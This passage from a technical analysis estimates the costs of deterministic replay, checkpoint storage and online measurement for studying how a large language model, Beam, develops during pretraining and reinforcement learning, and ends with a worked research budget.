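| OPEN-1B | The type of hardware, including ordinary computers | 5.2 to 6.8 times as long |

Beam's pretraining took about 17 days, counting only the steps that contributed to the final model. A 2% slowdown would have added about 8 hours, less than the roughly 13 hours that its packed metrics took. A slowdown like OPEN-1B's would have extended the 17 days to three or four months.

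OPEN-1B is slow because it makes all hardware follow the same order of operations and the same rounding rules. These constraints let its designers offer replay of any step on a single device, with checkpoints saved every 100 steps. However, Rhyner and colleagues point out that the project has not reported a replay on a different number of devices.

CertiSum adds numbers without rounding, so it doesn't need to fix the order of addition. It works with MXFP4, a 4-bit format in which each block of 32 numbers shares a scale. Measured in units of half that scale, each number is a whole number no larger than 12, so the product of two is at most 144. The GPU adds these products in a format that holds every whole number exactly up to $2^{24}$. If all the blocks have the same scale, the GPU can add 116,000 products in any order without rounding. Different scales lower this limit, so CertiSum checks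 for results that could have been rounded and recomputes them. In tests on web text, 99.2% of the results were within the limit. The program still uses slower exact routines for attention and most weight gradients, which explains much of the slowdown.

Other estimates concern single operations. *DASH* (2026) reports that the deterministic mode of *FlashAttention-3*, a fast implementation of attention, reduces throughput by up to 37.9%, and it speeds up the deterministic backward pass by up to 1.28 times. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) estimates that fixing the order of additions reduces matrix-multiplication throughput by about 20%. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports using deterministic routines throughout the training of a leading open model with "minimal performance overhead", but gives no figure.

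Making communication between GPUs repeatable can also slow training. vLLM's *Reproducibility*, a guide to repeating reinforcement learning runs exactly, sets NVIDIA's communication library to use rings. This is harmless in the guide's example, which trains a model with 0.5 billion parameters, but on thousands of GPUs, rings would handle small messages much more slowly than trees.

Teams may accept the overhead of exact replay for reasons other than studying how models develop. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues compare runs bit by bit in *OpGuard* to find bugs and hardware errors in production training, because differences in loss and gradient norm are too noisy to locate the cause. If a loss spike disappears in an exact replay, a temporary hardware error probably caused it, whereas in an ordinary replay, rounding differences could also make the spike disappear.

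### How far an inexact replay drifts

Rhyner and colleagues measured drift by training an 8-billion-parameter model in MXFP4 for 200 steps and, every 40 steps, changing how they divided the work among one to four GPUs. Without CertiSum, the loss matched that of an uninterrupted run exactly until the first change, then differed by up to 4.2% on web text and 3.0% on code. With CertiSum, the losses, weights and optimizer state all matched. They also matched in an ordinary run that stopped and resumed at the same points without changing its layout.

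Drift was even larger between an AMD and an NVIDIA GPU. The losses typically differed by 0.75% on web text (maximum 13.34%) and by 1.19% on code (maximum 20.10%). These runs used only 4,096 tokens per batch, which makes the loss noisy, so the largest differences may overstate how far the models had diverged.

Drift also depends on the number format. When Rhyner and colleagues split the model across four GPUs instead of two, 18 times as many of its next-token predictions changed in MXFP4 as in a common 16-bit format. Beam's pretraining used 16-bit weights and batches of 50 million tokens, so a replay of it might drift much less. Wen and colleagues' repeated runs differed by at most 0.02%, which also suggests that drift can be small but doesn't show how large it would be in long pretraining runs.

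A team can measure drift in its own replay if the original run saved a checkpoint at the end of the replayed stretch. Let $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$ be the original weights at the start and end, and $\theta_1'$ the weights at the end of the replay. The relative drift is

$$\frac{\lVert\theta_1'-\theta_1\rVert}{\lVert\theta_1-\theta_0\rVert}$$

A value of 0 means the replay ended in the same place, and 0.02 means the gap between the two endpoints is 2% of the distance the weights travelled. The formula needs the 32-bit master weights, not the rounded 16-bit copy.

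Large runs also produce evidence about drift when they repeat steps after a crash. If Reflection kept both sets of logs for the steps that Beam's job repeated, it could compare them step by step and measure drift at full scale without running anything again.

### Which indicators tolerate drift

There have been few direct tests of this, but the way an indicator is calculated gives a good idea of how sensitive it is.

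| Indicator | Use after a small drift | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on a fixed probe set | Usually reliable | Small changes on many tokens largely cancel |
| Typical gradient norm over a stretch | Usually reliable | It doesn't depend on one exact step |
| Approximate onset of a lasting structure | Reliable if the change takes many steps | A small shift in timing hardly matters |
| Largest attention logit at one step | Unreliable | It can depend on one token in one text |
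| Exact step and height of a brief spike | Unreliable | A small change in the weights can move or remove it |
| Effect of a single training example | Often unreliable | The effect may be smaller than the drift |
| Text that the model generates | Unreliable | One changed token alters everything after it |

The last row has the strongest evidence. Rhyner and colleagues had a model answer 32 questions by always choosing the most probable next token, with no random sampling. They then processed the questions in batches on four GPUs instead of one at a time on one GPU. This changed 7 of the 32 answers in a deterministic 16-bit version and all 32 in ordinary MXFP4. The model's average ability presumably changed very little, since its weights were the same.

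An inexact replay would probably be good enough for studying induction heads. Olsson and colleagues saw them form in the same range of training in models of very different sizes, which suggests that the timing doesn't depend on small rounding errors. A replay could show step by step how an induction head formed, although two events a few steps apart might happen in a different order than in the original run. Running the replay twice would show whether that order is stable.

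Some measurements, such as per-example gradients at a saved step, require no training, so they don't drift. Rounding still affects them slightly, but the error can't build up over many steps. For Beam, one batch takes about 5 GPU-hours at normal speed, and a smaller group of GPUs could process it in pieces.

### The price of a replay on 6,144 GPUs

At Beam's normal speed of about 3 seconds per step, the 250 steps between two checkpoints take 12.5 minutes, or 1,280 GPU-hours. Starting the job can use several times as many GPU-hours, since a typical restart took about an hour, or 6,144 GPU-hours. Detecting the failure, shutting down and rescheduling took 5.5 minutes, and initialising the training program took another 4.2, so the first new step came after 9.7 minutes. A planned replay would avoid the detection time.

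The job then typically needed 50 minutes to reach 95% of its normal speed. Nineteen attempts crashed again before reaching full speed, so a replay may have to be restarted.

A 250-step replay would therefore take about 2,300 to 7,400 GPU-hours. The lower figure is for a job that reaches full speed at once. The higher one adds a full hour to the normal training time, even though the job completes some steps while it speeds up. The higher figure is 0.2% of the GPU time used to pretrain Beam.

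The spacing of the checkpoints determines how much extra training the job must repeat before it reaches the steps of interest. If those steps begin at a random point between checkpoints, the cost is roughly

$$\text{GPU-hours}\approx P\left(h+\frac{(D/2+w)\,t}{3600}\right)$$

where $P$ is the number of GPUs, $h$ the start-up time in hours, $D$ the number of steps between checkpoints, $w$ the number of steps to measure and $t$ the seconds per step. For 50 steps of Beam's pretraining, with an hour for start-up, this gives about 7,000 GPU-hours if checkpoints are 250 steps apart and 19,200 if they are 5,000 apart. The wider spacing needs only a twentieth of the storage, about 0.7 PB instead of 14.6 PB for full checkpoints. Start-up takes up so much of the first figure that saving more often than every 250 steps would make replays hardly any cheaper.

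Flor's parallel replay is much less practical at this scale, because each worker would be a training job with thousands of GPUs. A team that wants to examine ten stretches would do better to keep one job running and load the checkpoints in turn. This would avoid most of the initialisation, but it's unclear whether the job would slow down again after each load, since Reflection doesn't explain why speed recovers so gradually.

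Using fewer GPUs would also reduce the GPU time spent on start-up. Beam's 7.7 TB of training state would fit in the memory of 27 GPUs with 288 GB each, though activations would require more. With 256 GPUs, the 250 steps would take about 5 hours at the same efficiency per GPU. But using fewer GPUs changes how the work is divided, so an ordinary replay would drift. CertiSum is designed to remove that drift, but Rhyner and colleagues tested it on at most four GPUs, for 200 steps, on models without experts. Without such a method, a team has to choose between a close replay on a large cluster and an approximate one on a smaller cluster.

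Either choice requires a full checkpoint whose optimizer state has not been heavily rounded.

### Asynchronous reinforcement learning

A replay of pretraining reads its data from a fixed sequence, but in reinforcement learning the model generates its own data, so one difference in its weights can change what it learns from next. Exact replay is still possible if generation and training alternate in a fixed order. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes work by the SGLang and slime projects that made such training fully reproducible. An earlier step in that work, making SGLang's text generation deterministic, added about 34% overhead.

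Deterministic generation requires batch invariance, meaning that a prompt gets the same output regardless of which other prompts the GPU processes with it. Ordinary software lacks this property because it changes the order of additions with batch size. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) also keeps the order the same when the number of GPUs sharing the model changes, so the generation and training programs compute the same probability for each token.

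Asynchronous training adds differences in timing, which deterministic arithmetic doesn't remove. Suppose two attempts finish almost together and only one place remains in the next training batch. If they finish in the opposite order in the replay, the model trains on different data, so its weights differ and every later attempt may differ too. New weights can also reach the generating GPUs at a different point in an unfinished attempt.

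Hardware failures cause further differences. One of Beam's reinforcement learning runs lost about 7% of the groups of attempts in a batch to a fault across several racks. The software restarts interrupted attempts from the original prompt, sometimes on another machine. To reproduce all this, a team would need a log of which attempts entered each batch, which weights produced each token, when each failure occurred, and every response from outside tools.

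Replaying only the training side is much easier. If the team saved the transcripts, rewards, generation probabilities and a record of which transcripts were in each batch, the program can repeat the weight updates without generating anything. The generating machines made up about 80% of the resources in Beam's main reinforcement learning job, so this kind of replay would need roughly a fifth of its 10,500 GPUs. Reflection saved a checkpoint every two steps, so if it kept them all, a replay would have to repeat at most two updates to reach any point in the run.

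## A worked budget for a large run

Replaying 250 steps of Beam's pretraining takes about 2,300 to 7,400 GPU-hours. Whether that is expensive depends on what the alternatives cost and how many questions researchers ask later, so it helps to compare all three options in dollars.

### Three cost formulas

Online measurement makes the run longer, so its cost is a share of the cost of the run:

$$C_{\text{online}} = o\,G\,p$$

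Here $o$ is the overhead, $G$ the GPU-hours in the run and $p$ the price of a GPU-hour.

Dense storage has one bill that grows every month and another that grows with use:

$$C_{\text{store}} = 12\,Y\,m\,n\,s + Q\,k\,(s\,r + a\,p)$$

The team keeps $n$ checkpoints of $s$ gibibytes (GiB, about 1.07 GB) each for $Y$ years at a monthly price $m$ per GiB. Researchers later ask $Q$ questions and read $k$ checkpoints to answer each one. Reading costs $r$ per GiB, and analysing one checkpoint takes $a$ GPU-hours.

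For replay, the cost is the expected number of questions times the cost of one rerun:

$$C_{\text{replay}} = Q\,H\,p$$

where $H$ is the GPU-hours per rerun. Replays also need full checkpoints to start from, and the first half of the storage formula gives the cost of keeping those.

The online formula doesn't include the number of later questions because rereading a logged indicator takes almost no compute.

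### The same comparison for a climate simulation

Di Girolamo, Schmid and colleagues (2019) priced this choice for COSMO, a climate model, in *SimFS*. With "on-disk" analysis, a computing centre stores the entire output. With "in-situ" analysis, it stores nothing and reruns the simulation, with the analysis built in, for each new question. Their compromise, the SimFS system, keeps restart files (full checkpoints of the simulation) and a limited cache of output. When an analysis opens a missing file, SimFS restarts the simulation from the nearest earlier restart file and recreates the output.

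In the SimFS example, the simulation ran on 100 machines at \$2.07 per machine-hour and produced 50 TiB of output. Storage cost \$0.06 per GiB per month. Researchers ran 100 analyses, each starting at a random point, and the cache held 25% of the output. Over five years, storing all the output cost more than \$200,000, while SimFS cost less than \$100,000.

The saving comes from recomputing output files instead of storing them. At these prices, computing one 6 GiB output file cost \$1.15 and storing it for five years cost \$21.60, so the centre could recompute it 18 times for less than the cost of storing it. Restart files were six times as large, but there was only one for every 96 output files.

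Storing everything was cheapest when researchers ran many analyses within a short period. If the data had to stay available for two years and researchers ran fewer than about 20 analyses, rerunning the simulation with built-in analysis was cheapest. Di Girolamo and colleagues point out that when all the analyses are known in advance, a single simulation that includes them always costs least.

That last point also applies to model training, and it favours online measurement for questions a team can already state. The threshold of 20 analyses does not apply, because no team would retrain Beam for each question. Its pretraining would cost about \$35 million at current prices, while one full run of the simulation cost only about \$10,000.

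Relative to storage, recomputation is also about 30 times as expensive for Beam as for COSMO. This is because Beam's GPUs cost about five times as much per hour as COSMO's machines, cloud storage now costs a third as much as in the example, and Beam saves about half as much data per hour of computing. Repeating 250 steps of Beam's pretraining takes 1,280 GPU-hours, or about \$13,900, while keeping the resulting full checkpoint in ordinary cloud storage for five years costs about \$8,600.

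Start-up costs make the difference larger. Di Girolamo and colleagues excluded the wait before a restart from their costs because they assumed nobody bills for it. A Beam restart occupies all 6,144 GPUs while the job loads and regains speed, which costs about \$67,000 an hour.

SimFS also assumes that a restarted simulation will reproduce the original output bit for bit, and it can compare checksums to verify this. Climate modellers can get identical output without a significant slowdown, according to Di Girolamo and colleagues. For language models, the slowdown ranges from about 2% to several times the normal training time.

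### Prices in late 2026

Training Beam took 21.9 days on 6,144 NVIDIA GB300 GPUs, or about 3.2 million GPU-hours, so 1% overhead is about 32,000 GPU-hours. Reflection used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 of those days, so these figures are about 8% too high.

The closest market price is for the B300, the same generation of GPU, which rented for \$10.85 an hour on 28 November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Amazon's cloud company, AWS, charged more for guaranteed access, at \$14.04 per B300-hour from July, according to Converge Digest's *AWS Raises EC2 Prices by About 20% for AI GPU Reservations* (2026). For racks of the older GB200, AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* lists \$10.58 per GPU-hour, a price that was due for an update in October.

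The calculations below use \$10.85, which gives \$35 million for the run. That rate may be too low for a cluster as large as Beam's. IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'* reports that contract prices for B300 and GB300 GPUs fell by 10% in November. It also reports that Elon Musk saw prices rising for large blocks with fast networks and falling only for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs. At AWS's July rate, the run would cost \$45 million.

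Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing* lists four main storage classes. Reflection kept its training data in this service, so the service's prices are a reasonable guide. The table converts the rates for a single US region to prices per terabyte.

| Storage class | Keeping 1 TB for a year | Reading 1 TB | Minimum charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | \$224 | Free | None |
| Nearline | \$112 | \$9 | 30 days |
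| Coldline | \$45 | \$19 | 90 days |
| Archive | \$13 | \$47 | 365 days |

Reading a file from Archive once costs as much as keeping it there for three and a half years. Over three years, Archive is still cheaper than Coldline if researchers read each file no more than three times. They can read files less often by computing several indicators each time they load a checkpoint.

Other providers charge for archives differently. AWS's storage price list, *Amazon S3*, charges for a minimum of 90 or 180 days of storage in its slower archive classes. Restoring a file from these classes creates a temporary copy, and the customer pays for both the copy and the archived original.

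Moving data out of the cloud can cost more than reading it. Google Cloud charges nothing for transfers within a region, but it charges \$0.08 to \$0.12 per GiB for transfers to most destinations on the public internet. Moving all of Beam's full checkpoints out once would cost about \$1.1 million, nearly twice the price of keeping them in Archive for three years. The figures below therefore assume the analysis runs in the same region as the storage.

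### Four options for Beam

The storage figures in this table are for three years and don't include reading the data back. The replay figure doesn't include the checkpoints that replays start from.

| Option | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Every full checkpoint, Standard | 14.6 PB | \$9.8 million |
| Every full checkpoint, Archive | 14.6 PB | \$590,000 |
| Every weights-only copy, Standard | 1.9 PB | \$1.3 million |
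| Every weights-only copy, Archive | 1.9 PB | \$76,000 |
| Online measurement with 1% overhead | 32,000 GPU-hours | \$350,000 |
| Ten replays of 250 steps | 23,000 to 74,000 GPU-hours | \$250,000 to \$800,000 |

The storage class changes the bill by a factor of almost 17, more than the choice between full and weights-only checkpoints does. In the Archive class, storing all the weights-only checkpoints costs 0.2% of the price of the run.

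Analysing the copies adds to the cost. Suppose that loading one copy onto eight GPUs and scoring it on a million tokens takes 15 minutes, or 2 GPU-hours. Loading takes almost all of that time, because the arithmetic needs less than two GPU-minutes. A study of 150 copies, about as many as Pythia has for each model, would then cost about \$7,000 in reading fees and \$3,300 in GPU time. Reading and scoring all 1,890 copies would cost about \$129,000.

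Some indicators require much more computation. Estimating the local learning coefficient might take roughly 60 GPU-hours per checkpoint, which comes to \$98,000 for 150 checkpoints. The GPU bill is then much larger than the storage bill, so the team saves more by analysing fewer checkpoints than by using a cheaper storage class.

The table counts saving as free because Reflection describes its effect on training time as negligible. But if saving slowed the \$35 million Beam run by 0.22%, the lowest of Lablup's estimates for Solar Open, the slowdown would cost \$77,000, about as much as three years of Archive storage for the weights. This is an extra cost only if the team saves more often than it needs to for recovery.

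### What would change the ranking

Retention time matters most for full checkpoints. The table below shows how long each storage option takes to cost as much as 1% online measurement.

| What the team keeps | Standard | Archive |
|---|---|---|
| Every full checkpoint | 1.3 months | 21 months |
| Every weights-only copy | 10 months | Almost 14 years |

Whether replay is worthwhile depends on how many questions come up later. A single replay at the upper estimate costs about \$80,000, slightly more than keeping all the weights in Archive for three years. Online measurement at 1% overhead costs more than four replays but less than five. A team that expects dozens of questions about what happened between checkpoints should therefore try to work out in advance what data those questions have in common and log it during training.

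Whether storing checkpoints costs less than measuring online depends on the architecture. A model without experts that needed the same computation per token as Beam would have full checkpoints of only about 0.33 TB each. Keeping all of them in Archive for three years would cost about \$25,000, while 1% online measurement would still cost \$350,000. For Beam, keeping every full checkpoint costs more than the online measurement.

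As a given architecture scales up, storage grows more slowly than computation if the number of checkpoints stays the same. Doubling both the parameters and the training tokens quadruples computation but only doubles storage, though each gap between checkpoints then covers twice as many tokens.

Delay can cost more than GPU time. An overhead of 1% lengthens Beam's pretraining by about 5.3 hours. If each day of delay costs the company more than about \$1.1 million, online measurement at 1% overhead costs more than keeping every full checkpoint in Archive for three years. Replays don't delay the model under study, but they may delay the next one, since ten replays would occupy the cluster for 12 hours at the upper estimate.

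A team pays for online measurement immediately but for replays later, when GPU prices may have changed. Rental prices for B200 GPUs rose by 120% between January and the autumn of 2026, according to figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz reported in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. A similar rise would take an \$80,000 replay to about \$177,000.

Storage prices can rise too. In *Storadera Updates S3 Pricing*, Kannisto (2026) announced an increase in the storage company's price from €7 to €7.95 per TB per month and wrote that large hard drives cost more than three times as much as a year earlier. But even if Google Cloud tripled its Archive price, storing Beam's weights for three years would cost less than 1% as much as online measurement.

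### How many full checkpoints to keep for replay

Keeping fewer full checkpoints saves storage but makes each replay longer. Let $N$ be the number of steps in the run, $D$ the number of steps between full checkpoints, $c$ the cost of keeping one of them and $g$ the GPU-hours per step. The part of the cost that depends on $D$ is

$$\frac{N c}{D} + \frac{Q\,g\,p\,D}{2}$$

The first term is storage. The second is the repeated training, which averages half a gap per replay. The total is lowest when the two terms are equal, at

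$$D^{*} = \sqrt{\frac{2Nc}{Q\,g\,p}}$$

This square root has the same form as the Young/Daly rule for crash recovery.

For Beam, keeping one full checkpoint in Archive for three years costs about \$310, and each training step uses 5.12 GPU-hours. The best checkpoint spacing is about 730 steps with ten replays and about 2,300 with one. The table shows the full cost of ten replays that each measure 50 steps, with an hour for start-up.

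| Steps between full checkpoints | Storage for three years | Ten replays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | \$586,000 | \$764,000 | \$1.35 million |
| 1,000 | \$147,000 | \$972,000 | \$1.12 million |
| 5,000 | \$29,000 | \$2.08 million | \$2.11 million |

The total changes slowly near the best spacing, so a team doesn't need an accurate forecast of how many replays it will run. Spacing checkpoints 1,000 steps apart instead of 730 adds about 2% to the total. Start-up accounts for about \$667,000 of every total, so running several replays in one session could save more than adjusting the spacing.

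The formula assumes that questions are equally likely to concern any part of the run. Many developmental changes happen early, but replaying the beginning takes little time if the team saves the state at step 0. If induction heads formed at the same token counts in Beam as in Olsson and colleagues' models, they appeared between roughly steps 50 and 100. A replay from the start would get through those steps in five minutes once the job was at full speed.

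### Costs that the formulas leave out

Every checkpoint a team keeps is another copy of the model to protect. For a company that doesn't publish its weights, a checkpoint from late in pretraining is almost as valuable to a thief as the finished base model. It also hasn't had the later training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. A full checkpoint is even more useful to a thief because it includes the original optimizer state, which the thief could use to continue the training.

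The risk of theft depends more on how many people and machines can read the copies, and for how long, than on the number of copies, since a thief needs only one. Two thousand copies in one well-protected store may be safer than ten copies in ten places. Dense storage for research adds to this risk because it is useful only if researchers have access, often for years. Replays on rented GPUs add another place from which someone could steal a full checkpoint.

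Early checkpoints carry much less of this risk. A Beam checkpoint from step 500 has seen only 0.1% of the training text and has little commercial value, yet it may come from the period when the model was changing fastest. A team worried about theft can keep many early checkpoints and fewer late ones. It would lose some detail about late anomalies, such as the one He and colleagues found in Pythia-1B at step 116,000 of 143,000. Theft is a smaller concern for Beam because Reflection published its final weights.

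Engineers' time before launch is also scarce. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes how Reflection gave each part of the launch an owner, who tracked changes, set conditions for including them and ran the checks. Reflection then froze the code in a release branch. Even the fix for a crash caused by expiring login credentials missed the deadline, so engineers had to add it during the run. Building a new indicator takes time from work like this, and the indicator has to be ready by the same date.

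If engineers miss that date and leave 6,144 rented GPUs idle for a day while they finish an indicator, the company loses about \$1.6 million. An error in the measurement code that causes a single restart costs about \$67,000. Saving weights instead relies mostly on checkpointing code that the team needs anyway, and researchers can write the analysis afterwards.

### A mixed plan for 2% of the cost of the run

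Suppose the team sets aside \$700,000, or 2% of the cost of the run, to study how the model develops. This does not cover the metrics the team collects anyway to make sure training is going well. The plan below would cost about \$657,000 and leave \$43,000 in reserve.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Online indicators, limited to 0.5% overhead | \$175,000 |
| Scoring every weights-only copy on fixed texts soon after it is saved | \$43,000 |
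| About 1,970 weights-only copies, three years in Archive | \$80,000 |
| Up to 200 extra copies saved after alarms, three years in Archive | \$8,000 |
| A full checkpoint every 1,000 steps, one year in Archive | \$49,000 |
| The training text in its original order, three years in Archive | \$4,000 |
| Ten later studies of 150 copies each | \$103,000 |
| Two replays | \$195,000 |

**At every step**, the job logs the total loss and its token count, the gradient norm before clipping and the size of the update. It also records the data position, the version of the measurement code and the number of restarts so far. It saves the loss on each training sequence at first exposure. Each GPU updates running summaries of the largest attention logits, the expert loads and the ratio of the largest expert output to the median. A packed collective combines these summaries every 100 steps. At Reflection's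 rate of about one second per measurement, the collective adds 0.33% to training time, which leaves 0.17% for updating the summaries.

**Regular copies.** The job saves the 16-bit weights every 10 steps up to step 500, every 50 steps up to step 2,500 and every 250 steps after that. About five copies would fall within the range where induction heads might form, whereas Beam's actual schedule of one checkpoint every 250 steps would have put none there. Storage may be too slow for the job to save much more often than every 10 steps.

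From step 2,500 onwards, the training job needs no additional saves because it already writes a full checkpoint every 250 steps for recovery. A background program can extract the 16-bit weights from these checkpoints, and the team can then keep one full checkpoint in four and delete the rest. The team also keeps the full state from step 0.

A separate group of GPUs can score each checkpoint before it is archived, while it is still on the cluster's own storage, which avoids the fee for reading it back from the archive. Reflection's cluster had GPUs that could do this. The main job used only 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack, and the other 768 across the 96 racks were spares that ran less urgent work. If scoring a checkpoint takes eight GPUs 15 minutes, 16 spares could keep up with a checkpoint every 12.5 minutes. Checkpoints arrive faster during the first 2,500 steps, so the team would need to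 use more spares or let a queue build up.

**Alarms.** Each alarm moves ten copies from the rolling buffer to permanent storage. The budget allows for 20 alarms. If more than 20 go off, the team can raise the thresholds, because the regular copies continue either way.

The team doesn't compute per-example gradients or curvature during training. Researchers can compute both later from the saved checkpoints, using the archived training text for the per-example gradients. The team also doesn't try to record every step in the formation of a mechanism. Researchers replay the training between two checkpoints only when the checkpoints show that something important happened in that interval and the order of events matters.

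The team keeps the full checkpoints for only one year because replays become harder as it replaces its software and hardware. Deleting them also removes the copies that would be most useful to a thief. The team keeps the weights for another two years so researchers can test indicators developed later.

Replays are the part of the plan most exposed to future prices. If GPU rental prices double before the team runs the replays, the money set aside for two will pay for one.
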